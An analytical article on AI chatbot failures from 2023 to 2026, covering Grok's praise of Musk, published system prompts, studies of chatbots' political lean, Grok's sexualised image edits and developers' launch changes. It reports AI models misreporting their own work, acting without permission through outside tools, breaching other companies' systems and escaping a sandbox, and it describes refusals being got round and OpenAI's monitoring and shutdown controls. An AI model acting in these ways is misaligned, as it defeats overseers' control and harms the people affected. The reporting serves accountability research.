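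Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting". This may be true of the crudest examples, where users were plainly trying to get an embarrassing answer. But Grok also named Musk when someone asked who was the greatest person in modern history. The praise began within days of an update to Grok 4.1, so a change in the model is another possible cause. xAI did not answer Engadget's questions about it. In August 2026, users did manipulate Grok into posting offensive messages, as IBTimes UK (2026) reported, so the owner did not steer Grok in that incident.

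The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) compared Grok's reply account with its private chat. In the private chat, Grok answered that James had a "significantly better physique" than Musk. The difference suggests a cause specific to the reply account, such as its instructions or the posts it reads, rather than a fault in the model that the two forms might share. However, this was only one comparison, and the two forms may have been running different versions of the model.

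The reporter also checked Grok's prompts on GitHub, which xAI had updated three days earlier. The additions included an instruction not to base answers on the beliefs of Musk or xAI. Nothing in the prompts clearly explained the praise. If the published prompt was complete, Grok was praising Musk despite an instruction meant to make it more independent of him. But the instruction did not cover flattering comparisons, so Grok could follow it and still call Musk fitter than James.

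### What the published prompts can show

When xAI first published its prompts in May 2025, it and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies doing so, according to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. By November, the collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply account, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds before API requests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

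GitHub keeps earlier versions of each file and shows which lines changed and when. If Grok's answers shift the day after xAI adds a relevant line to the prompt, outsiders can suspect that line. They can then test it by using the API to ask the same model the same questions many times with the old prompt and with the new one. If Grok defers to Musk in 5 of 100 answers with the old prompt and 40 of 100 with the new one, chance would almost never produce such a gap. If the new prompt differs in several lines, the tester can remove them one by one to find out which is responsible, although two lines may have an effect only in combination.

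The New York Times ran xAI's prompts from different dates through the API to measure changes in Grok's political answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This method isolates the effect of the prompt but doesn't fully recreate the original conditions, because the model may have changed since xAI wrote an old prompt and API tests leave out the surrounding posts that @grok reads.

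The prompts can also serve as evidence in court. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that the British lawmaker Jess Asato is suing xAI over sexualised images, and that her lawyers allege Grok's system prompt stated there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". A written instruction like this can be more direct evidence of what a developer wanted the chatbot to do than a collection of its answers.

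### What the published prompts leave out

A published prompt doesn't show the training data or the reward signals, so readers can't tell from it whether xAI trained Grok to praise Musk. In May 2025 someone called for more transparency about these other ways of steering a model, and Babuschkin answered "Good point", according to The Decoder.

The published prompts may also be incomplete. xAI updated the collection by hand, and Willison argued after the antisemitic posts that it should update automatically whenever the company changed a live prompt. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether a file matches what Grok is using. In October 2026, researchers at Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, reported that some Grok requests contained additional instructions that users could not see, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026).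 These instructions may not be political, but outsiders who read only the published files cannot rule out their influence.

xAI also seems to have stopped maintaining the collection. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, rates it "Inactive" and gives the last change as six months old at a time when the collection had existed for about a year. That would put the last change around November 2025. xAI may have resumed since, but unless it did, the files no longer reveal anything about later changes to Grok.

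### Deliberate steering and its alternatives

Each possible cause of an answer that favours Musk should leave different signs:

| Possible cause | Signs that would support it | How it fits the 2025 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the system prompt | A sudden start, and an end when the developer removes the line | Confirmed for February and May |
| Training that favours the owner | The behaviour appears with different prompts and through the API | Possible in April, July and November, but unproven |
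| The model's own inference about whose view to give | The behaviour appears mainly when users ask what "you" think | The best explanation of the July searches |
| Manipulation by users | Ordinary questions do not produce the behaviour | A poor fit for the simplest questions in November |

Musk clearly wanted to influence Grok's politics. PolitiFact notes that he had accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised for weeks to overhaul it. The February and May instructions also suited his interests or his views. Two unauthorised changes in the same direction within three months make innocent error harder to believe, but an employee could have made either one to please him.

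Grok also often contradicted Musk, including on immigration and transgender issues, according to Platformer. The incidents show that people at xAI could steer Grok towards their employer's views within hours, and that at least two such changes reached the public. They do not show that Musk ordered either change. To find out whether he did, outsiders would need xAI's internal record of who edited the prompt, who approved the edit and what they had been asked to do.

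## Outsiders measure Grok's political lean and count its images, 2025 to 2026

On 4 November 2025, an election day in several American states, the conservative site PJ Media reported that Grok suggested voting Democrat when shown sample ballots and asked how to fill them in (*Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots*, 2025). Less than a year later, researchers found that a newer version of Grok nearly always preferred Republicans. Anyone with a few screenshots can argue that Grok leans either way, so newspapers and academics began to measure its politics.

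Testers measuring a chatbot's political lean need to fix their questions in advance, so that nobody can keep only the answers that suit an argument. They have to ask each question several times and decide beforehand how to score the answers. They also need a comparison, such as another chatbot or an earlier version of the same one, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Testers who made these choices differently have reached very different conclusions about Grok's lean.

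### The New York Times compares Grok's instructions

In 2025, The New York Times tested xAI's past system prompts with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government or the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third of the questions, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

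At least 21 questions therefore moved right and about 14 moved left. If the exact figures were 22 and 14, and each question was equally likely to move either way, 22 or more would move right about one time in eight, so the tally alone is weak evidence of a general shift to the right. It also leaves out how far each answer moved. The split between economic and social questions is harder to explain by chance, and suggests that xAI's instructions affected some subjects much more than others.

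Summaries of the newspaper's findings differ on the longer-term trend. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers grew steadily more conservative from May, except after an update that followed the antisemitic posts of July. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* focuses more on later changes that brought Grok back towards neutrality. It also lists some of xAI's adjustments, including presenting falling fertility as the greatest threat to civilisation and playing down right-wing violence.

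### The Washington Post compares six chatbots

In June 2026 The Washington Post tested the models behind six chatbots with political questions that researchers had designed. Each model had to answer in 30 words, with personalisation turned off. A reporter then marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both, and the newspaper checked that the models answered consistently. Schorr (2026), in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, gives the results:

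| Developer or chatbot | Left only | Right only | Both | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 points |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 points |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 points |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 points |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 points |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 points |

OpenAI's model gave a purely right-leaning answer once, which the newspaper reported as 3%. All the percentages fit a set of 30 questions, so Grok's lean to the left amounts to 12 left-leaning answers against 10 right-leaning ones, a difference too small to distinguish from balance. Schorr's headline describes OpenAI's results fairly well but Grok's poorly.

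Grok and Gemini have the same score in the last column, but Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok gave only one side in 73% of its answers. Somebody who asked Grok a single question would probably have got a one-sided reply. Grok looks balanced in the table because its left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly cancelled out.

The 30-word limit may have made one-sided answers more common by leaving little room for a second argument. Vetto tested neutrality in long conversations instead. Each chatbot model went through 54 scenarios three times, exchanging 26 to 30 messages with a model playing the user, and a panel of four models judged the results against 11 criteria. Of the five models tested, Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 30%. Giving both sides in a short answer is evidently a different skill from staying neutral while a user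 argues back, so a ranking for one doesn't predict a ranking for the other.

### Convovo asks two models to choose candidates

On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for. Tapan Parikh of Cornell led the study. Convovo published its code and every answer, which the journalist 林 (2026) used to reconstruct the method in *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

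The main sample covered 479 races for Congress and state governor. Convovo asked each model about each race three times, using the developers' APIs with web search on. In the prompt, Convovo named the race but not the candidates, asked whom the user should vote for, and added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." The researchers sorted the answers by the name or refusal at the beginning, and a person read the unclear ones.

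| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Answers choosing a Democrat or Republican | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Choices for the model's preferred party | 952 Republican | 1,082 Democratic |
| Share of choices between the two parties | 91.7% | 97.4% |
| Share of all answers | 66% | 75% |

The widely reported figures of 92% and 97% leave out refusals and the few answers that named other candidates. Including them lowers both shares considerably, but each model still favours the same party. The models agreed in less than 10% of the races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Both also often picked against the local favourite, with GPT choosing the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok choosing the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic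 ones.

These figures show how consistently each model preferred one party, but not how strongly. A model that rates the Democrat very slightly higher in every race will score 100% if it has to name one person, even though readers may hardly notice the preference when it can give a balanced answer. This probably explains much of the gap between Convovo's result for Grok and The Washington Post's, although the two also tested different tasks and possibly different versions of Grok.

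### How much of the lean came from searching

GPT was more likely to search for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok was more likely to search for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT also searched more often for the Democrat, and sometimes didn't search for the Republican at all, while Grok was more likely to look up both. Grok became more likely to suggest the Democrat when the Republican faced a controversy such as claims of sexual harassment.

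Grok's search results included posts or pages from X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia and VoteSmart. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content deals with the last three, and such deals could affect which sources a model uses, even if no one intends a political effect.

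At TechCrunch's request, Parikh ran 30 races without web search and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT chose the Democrat in 24, a Republican in one and nobody in five. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was already "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training, and that Grok's came from its searches. A later run of all 479 races gave a similar result. 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT in 43.

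The conclusion about GPT is well supported, because its preference persisted without any web pages. The evidence about Grok is less clear, because it mostly refused to answer and may still have had a preference. Its three Democratic choices count against a fixed preference for Republicans. At the rate in the main test, three in a row would happen less than once in a thousand tries. But three races are very few, and Grok may have answered them for some unusual reason.

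Parikh had also removed search and added the candidates' names and parties at the same time, so the party labels, rather than the lack of search, might have made Grok refuse. Convovo also ran the original wording without search, which avoids this problem, but a model whose training ended before the primaries may not know who is standing.

Searching may have led Grok to choose Republicans, but that wouldn't explain why it searched as it did. Parikh suspected that both models were looking for reasons to support leanings they already had. The request for a single name may also have affected the search. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models one simple, open-ended question about each of 35 Senate races every day for 18 days and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Grok used The New York Times more than any other news outlet. This doesn't contradict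 Convovo, because a voter guide isn't a news outlet and Grok could have used both. But it suggests that Grok's sources were less partisan when users asked for information than when they demanded a choice.

### The extra text in Grok's requests

Each of Convovo's requests to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens of unseen text, roughly 900 words of English, which the researchers could not remove. Parikh said it might be "hidden instructions".

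Much of the extra text could instead be routine. A model needs some description of its search tool to use it, and xAI's published prompts had earlier included text that the company adds to API requests. Researchers could learn a little by switching search off and seeing whether the number of tokens falls, but only the company can show what the extra text contains. SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business was by then called, did not answer TechCrunch in time for its article.

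### OpenAI objects to the API test

OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the API and a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation". The company said ChatGPT users would not see such answers, and the researchers had found that the ChatGPT app refused the same question. Grok's app also refused. Parikh replied that he had later got round the refusals with simple prompts and received recommendations much like those in the study. He also argued that a political lean could affect less direct conversations, such as one about which issues matter most in an election.

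A study of real accounts supports OpenAI on direct questions. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each user's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports the preliminary result that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Some of these requests directly asked whom to vote for, but unlike Convovo's, they did not forbid hedging.

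The same study found that answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party when memory was on, an effect that an API test would miss. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), with no indication of which ones had drawn on memory. The shift was small, about a tenth of a point on that scale, and seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. A Democrat and a Republican in the same town could therefore get slightly different accounts of the same race without noticing.

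OpenAI was right that Convovo's percentages don't describe what ordinary ChatGPT users see when they ask for a name. But Parikh's results show that the app's refusals hide a preference and don't remove it. Refusals may be less dependable elsewhere, since McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates. The indirect conversations that worried Parikh remain the most important gap, because people are more likely to have them and a model has no obvious reason to refuse.

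### When a partisan lean is evidence of steering

A chatbot's political lean does not prove that its owner steered it. Musk gave more than $445 million in support of Republican candidates in the 2026 midterms, and his company's model, Grok, chose Republicans. But GPT chose Democrats even more consistently, although Sam Altman, who used to give mainly to Democrats, had supported more Republicans in recent years and said he was staying out of the 2026 elections. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, presumably did not want its chatbot to give purely left-leaning answers half the time.

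A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up a political lean from whichever outsider wrote the most convenient page, even if the company that makes the chatbot doesn't intend it. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' election answers. In tests by The Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

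A tester has to change something the owner controls and keep everything else the same to show steering. The New York Times did this with xAI's system prompts, so its test is better evidence of steering than Convovo's, even though the lean it found was much smaller. The Decoder adds that some of the prompt changes came directly after Musk complained about Grok's answers. That timing matters because a company can also edit a prompt to correct an error.

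Outsiders could use the same approach to measure the effect of Grok's sources. In a study of a Japanese election, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models invented voter profiles that differed in region, gender and policy views, and collected 36,300 responses. One of the models was a version of Grok 4.1 Fast that could search the web but not X. Asking the same questions of that version and one that can also search X would show how much Musk's own platform affects the answers. Outsiders can't measure the effect of training this way, because they would need the model as it was before and after the training step in question.

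Testers could also ask Grok about subjects on which Musk disagrees with the Republican party. Its answers should match the party's positions if its lean came only from training on conservative web pages, and Musk's if it was steered towards him. Because Grok 4 had searched for Musk's posts before answering in July 2025, testers would have to ask the questions with search both on and off.

### Counting the sexualised images

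Around the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, without their consent, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Grok complied, often in public replies. According to Techdirt, Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and called the result "perfect".

Because many of Grok's replies were public, outsiders could estimate how many sexualised images it had made, which they could not do from screenshots alone. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated three million, including 23,000 of children, Newsroom America reports.

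Researchers can estimate such a total by collecting the public posts, classifying a random sample and multiplying the share they find by the number of posts. The estimate for children is much less precise than the overall one because it depends on fewer pictures. If a sample contained 100 images of children, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 20% either way, or roughly 18,000 to 28,000 for an estimate of 23,000. With 25 such images, the margin would double.

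Judgement also adds uncertainty that a larger sample can't remove. It can be hard to decide whether a picture is sexualised, as Musk's bikini joke shows, and age is difficult to judge from a face, particularly in an altered picture. A collection of public posts would miss deleted replies and images made in private, so a count could be too low even if its definition was too broad. The problem would not be small even if the true number of children's images were a tenth of the estimate, which is 2,300.

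Each successful test of Grok produced another sexual image of a real person, whereas users could repeatedly check how Gemini drew historical people and gather evidence without hurting anyone. When Grok replied publicly, strangers could see the image and copy the request. Journalists and researchers therefore could not responsibly confirm the fault by repeating it, and doing so with pictures of children could have been a crime. The developer could have safely tested adult images before release by using photographs of consenting staff.

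xAI restricted the feature in January 2026, first limiting it to paying subscribers on X and then announcing a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Musk also warned that people who used Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after reports from X, and by July xAI was suing one of its users while facing lawsuits itself, Techdirt reports.

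These measures put much of the responsibility on users, but New Mexico holds the company and its owner responsible. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state has sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that warnings from staff were ignored. If the state can prove that staff gave those warnings, xAI could have learned of this fault without the public's help.

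## How developers changed their launch processes, 2023 to 2026

New Mexico's lawsuit may reveal what xAI's staff knew before Grok's image editing reached the public. After most of the earlier failures, the developer promised to find out more before its next release. Outsiders can often check whether a company kept such a promise, because it publishes test results, release notes and accounts of later incidents. Showing that a failure caused a change is harder, because the company may have already planned the change, or a lawsuit, a new law or an unrelated accident may have prompted it. The best evidence is a company statement that ties the change to the failure, particularly if the change addresses the same fault.

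### Google's testers and Pichai's memo

*A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) reports that Google presented Bard to testers on Monday 6 February 2023, two days before the chatbot's error about the James Webb telescope became news. Google had also already told the public to expect Bard within weeks. The Trusted Tester programme was therefore already under way when a Google spokesperson mentioned it in response to the error on 8 February. Google said it would use feedback to reach "a high bar for quality, safety, and groundedness in real-world information" before the wider release.

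Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, six weeks after announcing it. The company had asked its own employees to test Bard, and launched it despite at least some of their objections. Bloomberg reported in April that one employee had called Bard a pathological liar, that another had asked Google not to launch it, and that its advice on scuba diving could have killed someone.

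On 27 February 2024, after the scandal over Gemini's pictures of historical people, Sundar Pichai promised staff structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes and more red teaming. Four days earlier, Raghavan had promised only that Google would test extensively before Gemini drew people again and would act whenever it identified a problem. He said he could not promise that Gemini would never produce embarrassing or offensive results. Google kept people out of Gemini's pictures for six months instead of the few weeks Demis Hassabis had predicted, though the delay doesn't show what the company tested in that time.

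### The AI Overviews errors of May 2024

On 14 May 2024, eleven weeks after the memo, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are answers that a language model writes from search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon posted answers with advice to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on and to eat at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. These errors appeared in Google Search, which Raghavan had recommended in February to people who wanted more reliable information than Gemini gave them.

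Bing had the correct document for Gap's accounts but gave wrong numbers, whereas the model behind AI Overviews repeated what its sources said and presented a joke as fact. Hardly any serious page discusses how many rocks people should eat, so a search for the answer mostly finds satire. A test that only checked whether each statement appeared in the cited page would have passed both AI Overviews answers.

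Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published the company's explanation on 30 May. She wrote that Google had tested the feature with red teaming, samples of typical searches and a share of live traffic. Volunteers had also tried an experimental version for a year, and Google said they had used AI Overviews billions of times in that trial. The company had done roughly what the memo called for, but bad answers still reached the public within days.

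Reid argued that people had started to ask different questions. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat until the screenshots spread. Her argument explains the answer about eating rocks well, but it is a poor explanation for the one about putting glue on pizza, because people ordinarily complain about cheese sliding off. She also wrote that some of the most alarming screenshots were fake.

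Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satire and forum posts. Reid said that AI Overviews had broken the company's content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique searches. A false answer doesn't necessarily break a content policy, so this figure is weak evidence of accuracy.

The episode suggests that the changes in Pichai's memo had not worked, but the evidence is weak. Pichai had written to staff about the Gemini app, a different product. Eleven weeks may also be too short to change how such a large company launches products, and Reid did not say whether the new procedures had applied to Search.

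### Microsoft keeps testing in public

Microsoft changed Bing Chat quickly after the chatbot's hostile replies in February 2023, mainly by limiting the length of conversations. Its documents show much less change in how it tested the chatbot. In May 2023, Microsoft dropped the waiting list and opened the preview to anyone with a Microsoft account. By then, customers had held more than half a billion chats. The company wrote that it was adding safeguards based on what it saw in the preview and making changes every week in response to feedback.

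Microsoft thus continued to use the public as testers, and described "innovating and learning in the open" as part of a responsible approach. Its executives had defended the launch in much the same way in February. Weekly corrections can reduce how long a fault lasts, but users still have to encounter it first.

The same announcement suggests the turn limits were a stopgap. Microsoft promised a chat history so users could return to old conversations, and said it was exploring ways to bring context from one chat into the next. Both features could add old text to the model's input, and in February the Bing team had said that long sessions confused the model. Microsoft did not explain in the post how it would prevent that confusion.

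In February 2024, users found that they could make the chatbot, by then called Copilot, demand worship by addressing it as "SupremacyAGI". Microsoft called this an exploit and strengthened its filters. The episode is weak evidence that the old fault had survived, because users had written the prompt to provoke that reply, whereas Roose had been asking for help with a rake.

### OpenAI's promises of May 2025

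In its account of the flattering ChatGPT update, OpenAI made the most specific promises of any developer:

- Faults of behaviour, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could block a launch.
- Testers' qualitative warnings would count, even when an A/B test looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the launch process.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an opt-in "alpha" phase.
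- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise about sycophancy has the clearest evidence behind it. Three months later, OpenAI included results for sycophancy in the system card for GPT-5. It had scored each model's answers to a fixed set of messages that resembled real use, with a lower score meaning less sycophancy:

| Model | Sycophancy score | Change from GPT-4o |
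|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | |
| GPT-5, standard version | 0.052 | −64% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | −72% |

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, which it had not done properly in April. The standard version of GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. GPT-5's system card referred to the April episode, so the link between that failure and the new tests is unusually well documented.

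The scores have some limits as evidence of progress. OpenAI had rated answers for sycophancy during training and used the rating as a reward signal. If the tests rated answers in a similar way, part of the improvement may come from GPT-5 learning to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the rating detects. The scores also compare GPT-5 with a later version of GPT-4o, not the one that OpenAI withdrew. Finally, the result depends heavily on how sycophancy is defined. Klem and Peters used a wider definition and found a much higher rate in the ChatGPT app.

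On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard safety tests for new models. It had long tested for suicide and self-harm. It also published results for two versions of GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations:

| Subject | Answers that met OpenAI's standard, August version | October version |
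|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The August version had done very well on sycophancy. A model can evidently stop praising people's bad ideas and still handle a delusional or dependent user badly, which is a good reason to test the two separately. OpenAI reported on both subjects in the system card for its next model, GPT-5.1, in November. It added the new tests partly because of the flattering update and partly because a couple had sued the company in August over their son's suicide.

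The alpha phase is harder to trace because OpenAI promised it only "in some cases", so it can skip the phase for any particular update without breaking that promise. The year-long trial of AI Overviews also suggests that volunteers will miss some faults. But volunteers' written comments could have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI relied on thumbs up and return visits.

OpenAI has a mixed record on announcing updates. When it changed ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it listed known limitations such as unexpected variations in tone and pitch. In September, it wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to another model, but Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the switching only after they complained.

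OpenAI had also promised to let users choose from several default personalities in its first post about sycophancy, before people complained that GPT-5 was cold. It launched four with GPT-5 in August 2025 and added more with GPT-5.1 in November. The complaints may have influenced the later ones.

### xAI's three promises and the failure that followed

After Grok gave irrelevant replies about "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every change. According to Engadget, it also promised to stop employees from editing prompts without a review and to have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. xAI already had a review process, but the person who changed the prompt in May had bypassed it, so the promise about reviews was to enforce an existing rule.

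Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. xAI had published its prompts by then, but it blamed the posts partly on an old instruction that had never been in the public files. The review may have worked as promised and still missed the fault, because a reviewer who read only new edits to the prompt would not have noticed that a software update had brought back old instructions. Testing the whole system with a few dozen provocative posts after each update would have been more likely to catch it.

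xAI's monitoring is harder to defend. Grok posted in public for the 16 hours that the faulty update was live, so either the team did not notice the posts or it took that long to find someone who could stop them. The sexualised images at the end of the year were just as visible, yet xAI did not restrict the feature until January 2026.

Publishing the prompts was the most useful of the three measures because it let The New York Times measure how xAI's edits changed Grok's political answers. The published prompts are useful only while xAI keeps them up to date, and it seems to have stopped doing so around November 2025.

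### Anthropic's prompts and continuous tests

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for Claude's consumer apps in August 2024, nine months before xAI did the same. No public failure had forced it to do so. The published text has sometimes omitted instructions for tools such as web search. It also doesn't cover Claude Code, so programmers could not have found in it the April 2026 instruction that limited the length of Claude's replies.

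Anthropic said it decided to run evaluations continuously on its public systems because of three server faults in August and September 2025. The change suits those faults, because a test on a correctly configured server could not have detected misrouted requests. Even so, about six months later, users were complaining about Claude Code well before Anthropic had found all the causes of the problems.

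Continuous testing might not have helped in the second case. The most obscure bug affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, and automated tests normally run without a break. Anthropic had also lowered the default effort deliberately. Many users disliked that decision, but it was not a malfunction that tests could detect.

### Which changes the failures caused

Developers mostly repaired the fault that the public had found, and the next failure came from a part of the product that the repair did not reach. Google was fixing Gemini's pictures when its search summaries went wrong, and xAI had tightened its control of new prompt edits when an old prompt came back. The promises differ more in how firmly the evidence ties them to a failure:

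| Failure | Promise | Evidence that the developer kept it | Did the failure cause the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard's telescope error, February 2023 | Feedback from trusted testers | Testers had Bard before the public did | No, Google had already planned the programme |
| Bing Chat's hostile replies, February 2023 | Corrections based on the preview | Weekly changes | It caused the turn limits, but Microsoft was already relying on public testing |
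| Gemini's images, February 2024 | Extensive testing before images of people returned | A six-month delay | Yes |
| Gemini's images, February 2024 | Better launch processes | Red teaming of AI Overviews, which still failed | Unclear, since Google may have planned those tests earlier |
| Flattering ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Tests for sycophancy | Scores in the GPT-5 system card | Yes, OpenAI made the link itself |
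| Flattering ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Announcements of subtle updates | Mixed | Probably |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | Published prompts, reviews and monitoring | xAI published the prompts, but another failure lasted 16 hours | Yes for the published prompts |
| Claude's server faults, August 2025 | Continuous evaluations | Anthropic said it would run them, but gave no separate results | Yes, Anthropic made the link itself |

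Even a "yes" in the last column doesn't rule out that the company would have acted anyway. OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users before April 2025, and might eventually have added tests for sycophancy without the scandal. The public's complaints probably affected when OpenAI added the tests more than whether it added them.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

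OpenAI's promise that bad behaviour could block a launch was difficult to check for more than a year, because companies seldom announce that they have decided not to release a product. One such decision became public on 28 September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision to Reuters. The model was to succeed GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

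OpenAI's new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" in these other respects.

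OpenAI moved on to later models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although Beaumont (2026) called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

The decision closely matches what OpenAI promised in May 2025, when it included deception on its list of faults that could block a launch. Until then, the company had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Like the earlier flattering update, GPT-6.1 Astra had improvements that users would have noticed, but this time OpenAI did not treat them as reason enough to launch. Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, and poor test results supported those concerns. The case therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch only because a few testers felt that something was slightly off.

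Events in the summer of 2026 offer a more direct explanation. In June, Stanciuc reports, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for caution, the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities.

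A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems will worry much more about a model that tries to use outside tools without permission. Jain's comments fit this concern. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes her as wanting development to be safe both inside the company and after release. The flattering update had not raised concerns about safety inside the company, because it was harmful only once people were talking to it.

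Governments were also pressing OpenAI to be careful. In May 2026, the company published a framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government asked the company to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to approve access customer by customer. Beaumont notes that the shelving became public the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. That was a convenient time to look responsible, but making a better impression at one meeting would be a weak reason to give up a finished model.

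OpenAI has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. Some of them apply long before a launch. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model is online, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. On the day the shelving became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. These measures address the escapes and break-ins of 2026, but they would not have stopped a chatbot from praising a soggy cereal cafe.

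OpenAI has also broadened its methods of testing behaviour since 2025. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and staff use, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing, which deliberately puts a model's alignment under stress. These methods might reveal many faults besides sycophancy, so the April update alone can't explain why they exist.

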